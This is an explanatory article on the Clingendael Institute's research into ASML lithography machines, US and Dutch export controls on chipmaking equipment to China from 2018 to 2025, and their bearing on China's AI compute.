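# The Clingendael Institute on semiconductors, export controls and ASML's sales to China

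## Clingendael, ASML and the first export ban, 2018 to early 2022

The Clingendael Institute (formally the Netherlands Institute of International Relations Clingendael) is a think tank and diplomatic academy in The Hague, formed in 1983 by the merger of five smaller institutes. Since about 2020 its researchers have written regularly about semiconductors, especially about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced ones. The United States has pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to keep those machines out of China, and these publications deal largely with what that pressure means for the Netherlands and Europe.

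### Who writes and who pays

The institute's work on the subject comes from its China Centre and a group of technology researchers around Maaike Okano-Heijmans. Ingrid D'Hooghe has been coordinator of the China Centre, where Xiaoxue Martin and Tobias Koster do research. Okano-Heijmans is listed in Clingendael's *China's Digital Power* (2022) as programme lead for the geopolitics of technology and digitalisation. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China specialist at the institute, often wrote with Sanne van der Lugt, who in early 2022 worked at the LeidenAsiaCentre, a research centre affiliated with Leiden University.

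The technology researchers had early contact with the industry. A Clingendael webinar, *The semiconductor industry squeezed*, featured Okano-Heijmans and her colleague Brigitte Dekker alongside ASML's senior director for government affairs, a public affairs expert from the German chipmaker Infineon and a director from the Dutch economics ministry. Dekker also wrote an article with an Infineon employee for MERICS, a German institute that studies China. *The rise of geoeconomics* describes European chip companies as caught between American export restrictions and China's drive for self-reliance.

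Much of the money comes from the Dutch state. On 26 May 2021, the institute and the foreign ministry signed an agreement to set up the China Knowledge Network (China Kennisnetwerk), which supplies Dutch ministries with research on China, according to Clingendael's *Research experts*. The foreign ministry funds the network and manages it with Clingendael and the LeidenAsiaCentre, according to a note in *Dynamics of De-Risking*, published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, another think tank. Clingendael therefore helps run a body that pays for Clingendael reports. The foreign and defence ministries commissioned another series, the yearly Strategic Monitor.

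Clingendael calls its research independent. Ministries have real influence because they choose many of the research questions, but there is little sign that they dictate the conclusions. In *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, published in the institute's own online magazine, the Clingendael Spectator, Van der Lugt and van der Putten doubted whether the Dutch government understood American motives.

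The institute also has no single position on ASML. In reports for the China Knowledge Network, the authors are responsible for the content and opinions, and the same rule applies to HCSS's *Strategische Monitor 2021-2022* (2022). Articles in the Spectator appear under their writers' names. One Clingendael fellow wrote a chapter of *Dutch semi-conductor interests in Asia*, a joint publication with the LeidenAsiaCentre, "in a personal capacity".

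### How a lithography machine prints a chip

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers built on a silicon disc called a wafer. To make one layer, a chipmaker deposits a thin film on the wafer and covers it with a light-sensitive coating. The lithography machine then shines light onto a mask that carries the circuit pattern, shrinks the image and projects it onto a small area of the coating. It shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until the pattern covers the whole disc. A chemical bath washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film where the coating is gone.

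The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers use a simple formula for the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They are called immersion DUV machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and gives a limit of roughly 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit near 10 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the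 beam with mirrors, which is part of why it is so hard to build.

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 36 nanometres by splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and printing them one after another, slightly offset. Each extra round requires its own mask, more deposition and etching, and more machine time, and it adds a chance of misalignment that ruins chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought its first 7-nanometre chips (the figure names a generation and doesn't measure any feature) into volume production in 2018 with immersion DUV alone. Huawei's Kirin 9000S, a Chinese phone chip of the same nominal generation, was probably made with repeated DUV exposure too, according to Tom's Hardware. Van der Lugt (2024) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, that mass production without the advanced machines is impossible.

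The same trade-off links ASML to AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. AI processors pack tens of billions of transistors onto one chip, and finer patterns allow more calculations per chip and per unit of electricity. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI processor of 2020, on its 7-nanometre lines, so DUV was good enough for the AI hardware of that time. Later generations moved to EUV. A country that cannot buy EUV machines can still make AI chips, but it gets fewer working chips from each wafer, at a higher cost, and its chips fall further behind as the rest of the industry advances. American advisers had made this connection by March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a "policy of presumptive denial" of export licences for both EUV and DUV machines, according to van der Lugt and van der Putten.

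ASML's market position makes such a policy possible. Hetzner (2021), in *‘Gone too far’*, described the company as having a complete monopoly on EUV, and van der Lugt and van der Putten put its share of the DUV market at 95 per cent, with the Japanese company Nikon supplying the rest. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, considers this chokepoint unique in digital technology because ASML depends on a network of mostly European suppliers that is almost impossible to copy.

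### Licences, thresholds and American reach

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen states on which technologies to control, classes EUV machines as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU has a common regulation for such goods, but each member state decides on its own exports. The Dutch government has told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it does not want to hand that power to the EU.

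The control works in two stages. First, the government sets a licence requirement, using technical parameters that describe a product, not a company. A manufacturer whose machine meets the description must then apply for an export licence, which the government grants or refuses. ASML (2025) likewise says that it applies for licences and the government decides. A licence requirement is not a ban, but it has the same effect if the government refuses every application for a given country.

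American law can apply to a Dutch machine in two ways. The first is the de minimis threshold. If American parts make up more than 25 per cent of a foreign product's value, the exporter needs an American licence to ship it to China. The second is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which can cover goods made abroad with American technology even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 Washington widened this rule to cut Huawei off from the chips that TSMC made for it.

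ASML's EUV machines stayed below the 25 per cent threshold, according to van der Lugt and van der Putten. American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop a sale to China.

### How the EUV sales stopped

In 2018 the Dutch government approved a licence to export EUV technology to China. It was then on good terms with Chinese technology companies, and van der Lugt notes that the prime minister, Mark Rutte, gave Huawei an award that year for its contribution to the Dutch economy. American officials began to lobby against the licence within months, and staff of the US Department of Defense met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, before ASML had shipped any EUV machines to China, and the government did not renew it.

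Accounts of this decision differ. Van der Lugt and van der Putten wrote in the Spectator that the Americans got the Dutch to "revoke" the licences and that Rutte agreed to "ban" the exports. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) described ASML as "barred" from shipping. OSW, a Polish state-funded institute, wrote in *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) that ASML has had to apply for a licence since 2019.

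Van der Lugt's later account, that a licence expired and the government declined to renew it, is the most precise. The licence requirement cannot date from 2019, because the government had already granted a licence under it in 2018. "Revoked" is also wrong if the licence simply expired, though "ban" is a fair description of the effect. Van der Lugt, who had co-written the earlier article, still wrote in 2024 that American officials lobbied the Dutch to revoke the licences, but she described the outcome as a decision not to renew them. A member of the Tweede Kamer also referred to licences that were not renewed, but the member's question follows van der Lugt's argument so closely that it hardly counts as independent confirmation. Better support comes from a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post that the government has denied ASML permission to ship since 2019.

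It is unclear when Rutte agreed. The Americans persuaded him before the licence expired in June, according to the 2024 account, but in the Spectator article he agreed only after White House officials shared a classified intelligence report in July. Both could be true if the licence lapsed while a renewal was still under discussion, but this is not in either article.

A government that refuses an export licence, rather than banning the export, makes no new law and can decide differently next time. Van der Lugt reports that Washington did not trust the Dutch to keep refusing indefinitely and looked for firmer control.

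Her explanation of American motives is more open to dispute. The official argument was that the best chips could end up in advanced weapons, but Van der Lugt sees an attempt to buy time for American industry, which had discovered in late 2017 how much it depended on Asia and Europe for 5G networks and chips. As evidence, she points out that American companies could still sell China their most advanced etching machines in 2019, after ASML had lost its EUV sales. This shows that the burden fell unevenly but not that security was a pretext, since a government that wants to slow a rival's chip industry would sensibly start with the one machine that has a single supplier.

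The immediate damage to ASML was limited because it could still sell DUV machines to China. It sold 2 billion euros' worth of these older machines there in 2021, according to the Reuters report. In the first quarter of 2022, Chinese demand for DUV accounted for 34 per cent of ASML's sales, according to van der Lugt and van der Putten. Because China could not buy EUV machines, the older ones had become more important to both ASML and its Chinese customers.

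### The 2021 report on technological cooperation with China

Clingendael's first large study of the field for the government was *Technologische samenwerking met China* ("Technological cooperation with China"), dated October 2021 and published on 4 November. The China Knowledge Network requested and paid for it, with the ministries of economic affairs and education as co-commissioners. These details come from the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022), the letter in which foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra gave the cabinet's response.

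The assignment was to map cooperation between Dutch and Chinese companies and research institutions in three fields: semiconductors, photonics (technology that uses light to carry or process information) and the development of medicines and vaccines. For each field, the researchers identified the main players, their interests and their existing partnerships, and considered these alongside what is known about how the Chinese state directs its companies and universities. The cabinet valued the study mainly as a reference work for companies and universities to consult before taking on a Chinese partner.

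According to the analysis, Dutch companies and universities act largely on their own, while the Chinese state steers Chinese ones and actively seeks foreign technology. This creates the risks of unwanted knowledge transfer and one-sided strategic dependence. Unwanted transfer happens, for instance, when a company must hand over technology to do business, or when civilian research ends up in military use. Because both risks stem from how China's political economy works, Dutch policy can reduce them but not remove them.

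The finding on semiconductors was fairly reassuring. *Technologische samenwerking met China* (2026), a later summary by the China Kennisnetwerk's secretariat, reports that the knowledge gap between the two countries remained large and that Chinese interest persisted, especially on the academic side. This suggests that university research was more vulnerable than equipment exports.

The report weighed the risks against substantial Dutch interests: access to the Chinese market, research budgets, finance, knowledge and talent. A drastic cut in cooperation would weaken Dutch innovation and, in time, Dutch competitiveness, so the researchers advised the government to keep cooperating while identifying and limiting the risks as well as it could. That required better knowledge of Chinese technology policy and clearer guidelines. They also found that the government's motto, "open where possible,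 protect where necessary", gave too little help with actual choices. They left politicians to decide which risks were acceptable and which interests came first, and even suggested that the motto might have to be reversed, to open where necessary and protect where possible.

The report advised the government to work towards a balanced mutual dependence with China, preferably through the EU, so that neither country could easily cut the other off. ASML is the obvious Dutch asset for this purpose. Applied to its machines, the advice favours continued sales, since a customer who can no longer buy them has a strong reason to develop a substitute. It offers less guidance when an ally presses the Netherlands to stop selling, as one had in 2019.

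In May 2022 Hoekstra welcomed the findings as consistent with existing policy. Most of the measures in his letter concern universities: a national guideline, an advice desk that opened in January 2022, and a planned screening of researchers from outside the EU. The letter covers export control in half a sentence and does not mention ASML. The American chip rules of October 2022 made both central to Dutch policy on China.

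### Europe's dependence on Chinese chip factories

In January 2022 Clingendael also presented *China's Digital Power*, a collection by a group of engineers and China scholars called Digital Power China. Its chapter on semiconductors, *Europe’s dependence on Chinese semiconductor manufacturing*, is by Kleinhans and Lee (2022), neither of whom worked at Clingendael. The chapter can be mistaken for Clingendael's work because the institute hosts the whole report on its website. The institute's own researchers contributed to two other chapters, one on AI and connected devices and one on Europe's response to China's digital influence abroad.

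Kleinhans and Lee looked at dependence from the opposite end of the supply chain. They argued that Europe relies more and more on Chinese factories, especially to assemble, test and package chips, the last stage of production. European governments were offering incentives for new plants to process wafers and had paid very little attention to this final step. A chip printed in Europe on an ASML machine may therefore still have to pass through China before anyone can use it, which gives Beijing its own means of pressure.

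## The dispute over the American chip rules, 2022 to 2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of their own machines. Two months later Sanne van der Lugt and Frans-Paul van der Putten argued in the Clingendael Spectator that Europe would bear most of the cost.

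### What the rules of October 2022 did

The stated aim of the rules was to hold back China's armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using AI and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The bureau also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

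Exporters now needed a licence to send China chips above a set performance level, or computers containing them. New versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule extended this requirement to many chips made abroad. For chipmaking equipment, the bureau listed eleven types of machine that needed a licence for any customer in China. It also introduced an end-use control, which required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction if the exporter knew it was going to a factory in China that made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16/14-nanometre generation or better. Officials would normally refuse a licence unless the factory was owned by a company from the United States or an allied country.

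SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, shows how the two methods combined. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, SMIC's 14-nanometre plants lost access to all American equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants lost access only to the listed machines.

The rules also required American citizens to have a licence to service machines in China's advanced factories, even non-American machines. An American engineer at ASML therefore had to stop such work or apply for a licence. A year later the bureau exempted Americans working for companies from closely allied countries.

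### The Spectator argument

Van der Lugt and van der Putten argued that the American rules would not work without ASML, because it had 95 per cent of the DUV market. CSIS partly agreed. It thought the United States could reshape China's chip industry on its own in the short term. But it also thought that China would need decades to replace the missing American equipment by itself, and perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

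The Dutch government therefore had something to bargain with, but van der Lugt and van der Putten thought it also had a good deal to lose. ASML sold 5.4 billion euros' worth of DUV machines in 2020, almost 4 billion of it from the advanced types, and this income pays for research into the next generation. The two researchers feared that ASML would lose ground to its competitors if it were cut off from Chinese buyers. That would also hurt the EU, which wants to raise its share of the world chip market from 10 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent by 2030.

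However, the sales figures are worldwide, and even the 2 billion euros that ASML earned from DUV machines in China in 2021 included simpler models that nobody was proposing to ban. The threat to its research budget was real, but much smaller than if all 5.4 billion in sales had been at risk.

One of the paper's two reasons why Europe would lose more than the United States was that the rules focused on lithography and deposition, where it saw a European advantage, and left out etching, where American firms are stronger. The rule text only partly supports this. The October 2022 equipment list omits etching, but it also omits lithography. All eleven entries are deposition machines. CSIS counts deposition among the fields that American companies dominate, and reports that none of the eleven types had a foreign substitute. The list therefore affected American manufacturers first.

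The end-use control also covered etching machines. An American company that wanted to sell one to SMIC's 14-nanometre plants needed a licence it was unlikely to get, even if it did not know which chips the plants made. It could still sell freely to factories that made only older chips, so the claim that etching machines escaped the controls was partly right but too broad. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap by adding several types of high-precision etching equipment to the list, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

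Van der Lugt and van der Putten's other reason was that American firms get export licences more easily. In a footnote, they cite Commerce Department documents from 2021 showing that officials approved more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC and 69 per cent of those to supply Huawei. These figures show that American licensing was lenient before the new rules, but the article has no figures for European applicants. Its claim that Europeans did worse relies on Dutch companies that had complained to van der Lugt and van der Putten in private.

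They also doubted that security was the main American motive, and described the rules as a response to lost competitiveness. They cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had warned that America was not prepared to "defend or compete" in the AI era, but that warning was about defence as well as competition. The commission also had a technical reason for wanting to restrict lithography, since chips of 16 nanometres and below are the most useful for advanced AI. American companies complained to the bureau that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products, which would hurt the industry the policy was supposedly meant to help. Still, the authors were right that the effect would go well beyond weapons, because the same processors train civilian and military AI, and a rule that keeps them from the Chinese army also keeps them from every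 other Chinese user.

### Japan's interest

The article called a joint DUV ban a "no-brainer" for Tokyo. Nikon, ASML's only rival in DUV, sold 70 to 90 per cent of its machines to one customer, Intel, so a ban would mostly hurt ASML and might help Nikon keep up.

According to the paper, Nikon was advertising its machines in China as free of American technology, and some Chinese companies had switched to Japanese machines for that reason. If Japan joined a ban, Nikon would lose access to the market where it was looking for new customers.

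Two of Clingendael's own researchers, Alexandre Gomes and Maaike Okano-Heijmans, soon gave a different account of Japanese policy. They wrote the Japan chapter of *Dutch semi-conductor interests in Asia*, a LeidenAsiaCentre study of February 2023 on the Dutch chip sector's ties with six Asian countries. In the summary published by Clingendael, they attributed the Japanese government's involvement in the industry largely to economic security, in particular the wish for a stable supply of chips and materials, and did not cite Nikon's market share as a reason. They thought the Netherlands and Europe could learn from Japan's clear strategic objectives, which encourage companies and officials to act together.

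Japan once led the world in chips, and Gomes and Okano-Heijmans write that concessions to the United States led to its decline. Their history lends some support to the Spectator article, because it suggests that even a close ally can lose an industry by giving way to Washington on semiconductors.

### The 25 per cent threshold

Van der Lugt and van der Putten also worried about the de minimis threshold. If ASML sold a machine for 60 million euros and 9 million euros' worth of its parts were American (these figures are invented), the American share would be 15 per cent. This is below the 25 per cent threshold, so ASML would need no American licence to ship the machine to China. With 18 million euros' worth of American parts, the share would be 30 per cent and ASML would need a licence. If Washington lowered the threshold to zero, a single American component would bring either machine under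 its control.

The December 2022 paper warned that a lower threshold would open the way to an American ban on advanced DUV machines. Ten months later the bureau lowered it to zero, but only for immersion DUV machines with an overlay error of more than 1.5 and at most 2.4 nanometres. Overlay is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another, and it matters most when a chipmaker splits a dense pattern over several exposures. The zero threshold applied only if the machine was going to a producer of advanced chips and came from a country without an equivalent control.

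IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, a late 2023 article on a Dutch technology news site, reports that the limit fell to zero for ASML. That is too broad, since the rule names no company and kept the 25 per cent threshold for other equipment. The fear was justified, but according to the same article, the first use of the zero threshold affected only sales of ASML's NXT:1980i to a limited number of Chinese factories. Other Chinese factories could still order the machine.

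The exemption for countries with their own controls mattered more in the long run. It let the Dutch government choose between restricting the machine under Dutch rules and leaving the United States to restrict it. The Government of the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement in September 2024, as it announced in *The Netherlands expands export control measure* (2024). The MATCH Act of 2026 would put similar pressure on allies on a larger scale.

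### Why the EU did not take over

The Spectator article advised the Dutch government to seek support in Paris, Berlin and Brussels and to negotiate with the Americans at the European level. There the Netherlands could combine ASML with two other assets, the Dutch equipment maker ASM and the Belgian research centre IMEC.

Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told IO+ that in 2022 the Dutch government had called in Berlin and Paris for a European debate on ASML but found little interest. He said France wanted exports to remain a national matter.

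In October 2023 the Dutch party Volt proposed a stronger response to the new American rule. Its motion asked parliament to invoke the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law then about to take effect, which allows tariffs and other countermeasures against a country that uses trade to coerce a member state. Parliament rejected the motion. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, argued that the American restrictions were not directed against the Netherlands. Van der Putten disagreed, saying that Dutch sovereignty is at stake if Washington decides which Dutch machines may leave the country.

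Van der Lugt also wanted to use the instrument. She was by then speaking as a China expert for the LeidenAsiaCentre, but until the end of August she had been a senior policy officer for Volt's parliamentary group, working on foreign and European affairs among other subjects. Volt held the same view. That does not make it wrong, but Gehrke's description of the other European governments suggests that they would not have agreed on a joint position in 2023, however useful one might have been.

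### The Dutch security case

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American controls. All three governments kept the details secret, probably to give China less reason to retaliate, according to CSIS. Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measures on 8 March in a letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She said they aimed to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses and weapons of mass destruction, avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

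She would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list, which the EU adopts automatically. But additions require consensus, and Russia is a member. The government therefore used a provision of EU law that lets a member state set up its own list on grounds of public security or human rights.

The Dutch government published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* in the Staatscourant, its official gazette, on 30 June 2023, and the regulation took effect on 1 September. It covers some deposition equipment and, more importantly for ASML, the best immersion DUV machines. Under the resolution formula from the previous section, a lithography machine needs a licence if its smallest half-pitch is 45 nanometres or less, with k set at 0.25, and its overlay error is no more than 1.5 nanometres. Immersion machines, at about 36 nanometres, meet the first condition.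 The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit but sets k at 0.35, which gives about 50 nanometres for the same machines and leaves them uncontrolled. The Dutch overlay limit exempted the older immersion models, which the United States moved to restrict in October.

According to the explanatory note, these machines make chips that can contribute crucially to high-end weapons, so the government wants to know the buyer and the intended use before a machine leaves the country. This is reasonable, because once a machine is in a Chinese factory, the Dutch government has little control over which chips it makes. The expected burden was also modest. Officials predicted 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, for a small part of the companies' product range.

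The documents contain much less evidence. They do not identify a Chinese weapon or military programme that depends on such chips, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the policy "country-neutral". Schreinemacher's third aim, technological leadership, is also at least partly commercial. The Dutch government mixed security with industrial interests, much as van der Lugt and van der Putten had accused the Americans of doing.

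### Van der Putten's questions

Van der Putten (2023) discussed the gaps in this reasoning in *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests*, published on 18 July on 9DASHLINE, a website about Asian affairs. The essay represents his own view. He had co-founded and formerly coordinated the Clingendael China Centre, but was by then an independent researcher and consultant. Later that year, IO+ listed him as a senior research associate of the institute, though not an employee.

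He tried to reconstruct the government's assumptions. It might fear that China would use better chips directly against the Netherlands, for instance in cyberattacks. It might worry about Taiwan and stability in East Asia. Or it might believe that Europe has to support American policy in Asia to keep American protection against Russia. Each of these positions needs an argument that the government had not made in public, including an explanation of why advanced chips are dangerous to the Netherlands but slightly older ones apparently are not.

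Van der Putten doubted the geopolitical assumptions. He wrote that export controls were unlikely to stop China from building up its military power, and that European support for the United States in Asia would not necessarily keep the peace in Europe. The first objection is too strict, because controls can be worthwhile if they delay a rival or raise its costs, and few of their defenders promise more. The second is harder to answer, because the Dutch documents do not discuss the connection between Asia and Europe.

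He also thought it significant that the gazette refers to "public security" where the minister had said "national security". A simpler explanation is that EU law requires public security as the legal ground for a national list. His main request, that the government explain itself more fully, is still valid either way.

### The risk of Chinese countermeasures

In March 2023 Okano-Heijmans told the Dutch news agency ANP, in remarks republished by HCSS, that there was a real chance China would respond, but that nobody could predict how, or whether it would happen the next day or in half a year. She mentioned customs delays blamed on "administrative problems", and noted that in earlier disputes China had restricted tourism and the export of rare metals. She wanted the Netherlands to have a "European shield". She thought a very harsh response was less likely, because China's main quarrel was with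 the United States and it needed good relations with the EU.

In the same article, Joris Teer of HCSS pointed to raw materials for which Europe depends heavily on China, including gallium. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch regulation appeared, China announced that it would require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, both of which chipmakers use. The measure applied to all countries, so it did not punish the Netherlands alone, but it came within the half-year Okano-Heijmans had mentioned and was the kind of measure she had described.

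### The effect on China's AI compute

The controls' effect on China's AI compute depends first on how many chips China can make without EUV. China had no obvious domestic replacement for ASML when the controls began. In early 2023, CSIS estimated that machines from SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography company, were more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. SMEE's best model was still a prototype and used dry DUV, a generation before immersion.

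However, Chinese factories already had immersion machines from ASML. Huawei's Kirin 9000S, a 7-nanometre phone chip probably made with repeated DUV exposure, reached the market at the end of August 2023, days before the Dutch licence requirement took effect. The controls had not stopped China from making chips much more advanced than the American 16/14-nanometre limit.

A phone chip is easier to make than an AI processor, mainly because it is smaller. In a simple model, the share of working chips is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. If D is 0.3, about 74 per cent of phone chips of 1 square centimetre work, but only about 17 per cent of AI processors of 6 square centimetres do. Extra exposures tend to raise D, which reduces the share of working chips proportionally far more for large chips than for small ones. Controls on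 lithography can therefore severely cut a country's supply of AI processors even when it can print phone chips of the same generation.

How severe the rules' effects are depends partly on enforcement. Chinese companies had bought equipment as fast as they could before the rules arrived, and a machine sold to a factory that makes older chips may be just as useful in one that makes advanced chips. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it could not control what happened to equipment after delivery. The bureau acknowledged the concern about transfers within China, but replied that these also need a licence and that suppliers usually have staff on site.

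The Spectator article and van der Putten's July essay both discuss who pays for the controls and what they are for. Neither estimates how much computing power China would lose because of them.

Chinese companies could also rent chips instead of making or importing them. The American supercomputer control of 2022 applied to machines located in China or on their way there, so it largely did not cover a Chinese AI company that used processors in a data centre in another country. Restrictions on ASML's machines do not affect this kind of renting, because they limit only the chips that China makes for itself.

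## Export controls become part of economic security policy, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Clingendael's researchers increasingly treated ASML's export licences as part of economic security, which means protecting a country from harm through trade, investment, dependence on suppliers or the loss of technology. The Dutch government was moving towards the same approach. It also took back some of the control over ASML's exports that Washington had claimed in October 2023.

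### The licence returns to The Hague

On 6 September 2024 the trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that ASML would need a Dutch licence to export its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines from the next day. The United States had already begun to control these older immersion DUV models on its own. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. Sterling (2024) reported in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* that the US Commerce Department had updated its rules a day earlier, and that the Dutch rules adopted American wording for lithography.

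The decision eased two problems. Members of parliament had asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had struggled to keep up with two licensing systems. The Dutch government could now judge each application itself, and it stressed that the licence requirement was not an export ban. But it could not drop the requirement without losing the American exemption, which applies only to countries with an equivalent control.

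The Dutch requirement covers exports to any destination outside the EU, whoever the customer is, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The American rule was narrower in this respect, as it applied only to machines bound for producers of advanced chips. ASML expected to lose no sales, so it presumably thought the government would approve most of the extra applications. However, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly withdrawn a licence it had already granted for two newer models, which affected a small number of customers in China.

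Klever said that advances in technology had made these exports riskier. Chinese companies such as SMIC had learned to make advanced chips by exposing wafers many times on such machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the same week that Chinese companies would reach the 7-, 5- and eventually 3-nanometre generations this way, but with too few working chips per wafer to make economic sense. A government that wants chips for its armed forces may still accept a loss that a phone company would not.

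The change of government seems to have mattered less than the change of regulator. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* describes the new prime minister, Dick Schoof, a former head of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, as more suspicious of China than Mark Rutte. But it also notes that Rutte had departed from American policy only on ASML's freedom to maintain and repair machines in China. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and blamed American coercion, according to Reuters' *China blames US ‘coercion’ for new Dutch export controls*. In January 2025 Klever extended the licence requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment, starting on 1 April, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025).

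### From efficiency to security

Clingendael's June 2024 article *Technological de-risking in Netherlands-China Relations* describes the change in Dutch thinking behind such decisions. The government's motto, "open where possible, protect where necessary", dated from 2019. According to the article, a better summary by 2024 was "protect where necessary and invest in technological leadership", which leaves out openness.

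The change is clearest in the treatment of takeovers. In 2016 Chinese investors bought a majority of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia without controversy. When Nexperia bought the chip company Nowi in 2022, the purchase became one of the first that officials reviewed under a new investment screening law, which applied retroactively. They concluded that the law did not cover the purchase, but members of parliament still called for action. The government also put 2.5 billion euros into the chip industry around Eindhoven, ASML's home region, through Project Beethoven.

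Much of the pressure for the policy came from abroad. American officials raised the alarm about Chinese 5G equipment and ASML's exports, while the European Commission pushed the Dutch on investment screening and economic coercion. The Commission also gave the Dutch government political cover. Because the EU officially describes China as at once a partner, a competitor and a rival, the government could defend new export controls to Beijing and to Dutch companies while still seeking more trade. The article warned that the incoming coalition's planned cuts to research and the civil service might weaken the technological leadership that the policy was meant to build.

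In July three Clingendael researchers, Vera Kranenburg, Celine Leurs and Raoul Bunskoek, called the Dutch approach to de-risking "extensive but fragmented" in the Dutch chapter of *National Perspectives on Europe's De-risking from China* (2024), a report by the European Think Tank Network on China. De-risking means reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending trade with it.

Dutch policy was extensive because it covered many sectors, from chips and ports to medicines and raw materials. The EU divides such measures into protecting the economy, promoting its own industry and partnering with other countries. Of these, the Dutch had done most on protection, with investment screening, advice desks for companies and universities, and a fund to keep sensitive companies away from unwanted owners. Policy was fragmented because all twelve ministries took part. The paper bases that judgement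 on the number of ministries involved and describes no case in which they worked against each other.

The paper traces the policy to 2018, when a Chinese buyer was interested in Mapper, a struggling Dutch chip company. The US Department of Defense pressed the Dutch government to prevent the sale, and a senior official at the economics ministry asked ASML to buy Mapper instead. ASML agreed. Until then, according to the paper, The Hague had been relatively indifferent to losing strategic technology. The Dutch government was thus already using ASML for security policy, at American request, before it let the EUV licence lapse.

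The chapter also reports that China had not retaliated against the Netherlands specifically, partly because it still needed the machines that ASML could sell. If that is right, each new restriction on those sales gives China less reason to hold back.

### The report on quantum export controls

*Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker, 2024) is the institute's fullest statement of how governments should make export controls, though it covers quantum technologies rather than semiconductors. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scale for computing, secure communication and very precise measurement. Quantum Delta NL, which runs the Dutch quantum programme, commissioned the study. The researchers interviewed experts and held two workshops in November and December 2023.

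They chose a field in which nobody yet knew who the main suppliers would be. When the United States acted on chips, ASML already dominated lithography and China was trying to catch up. In quantum communication, China was level with the United States or ahead of it, and most work still took place in universities and start-ups. Governments therefore had time to plan that they had not had with chips.

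The workshops assumed competition with China and varied how closely EU countries work together and whether the United States consults its partners or acts alone. In the worst of the four resulting scenarios, the Netherlands faces American demands by itself and has to follow. In the best, a coordinated EU deals with a cooperative United States as an equal. The paper acknowledges that many consider this utopian, and predicts that American officials will keep approaching individual countries as long as export licences remain a national matter.

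The authors therefore recommend closer coordination of export controls within the EU and a more equal partnership with the United States. They also advise European countries to "identify and own choke points" while supply chains are still forming, so that others cannot do without Europe. That requires research funding and help for companies to grow. Governments also need enough officials to write and enforce the rules. The American export control office has a large staff, and a European government without its own experts can only react to American proposals.

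The same report says the Dutch government gradually realised that ASML's control of a chokepoint also made the country vulnerable to foreign pressure. A second ASML in quantum technology would presumably attract the same pressure. The report argues that countries with such companies should act together.

They propose doing this in two steps. First, the few EU countries with advanced capabilities in a technology, its "technology holders", agree on what to control. Then the other member states follow, using two articles of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. Under Article 9, a government that sets up a national control notifies the other member states. Under Article 10, another government can require a licence for the same item on the basis of the first country's list, once the Commission has published it. The Netherlands had already started this process for chip equipment and Spain for quantum technology.

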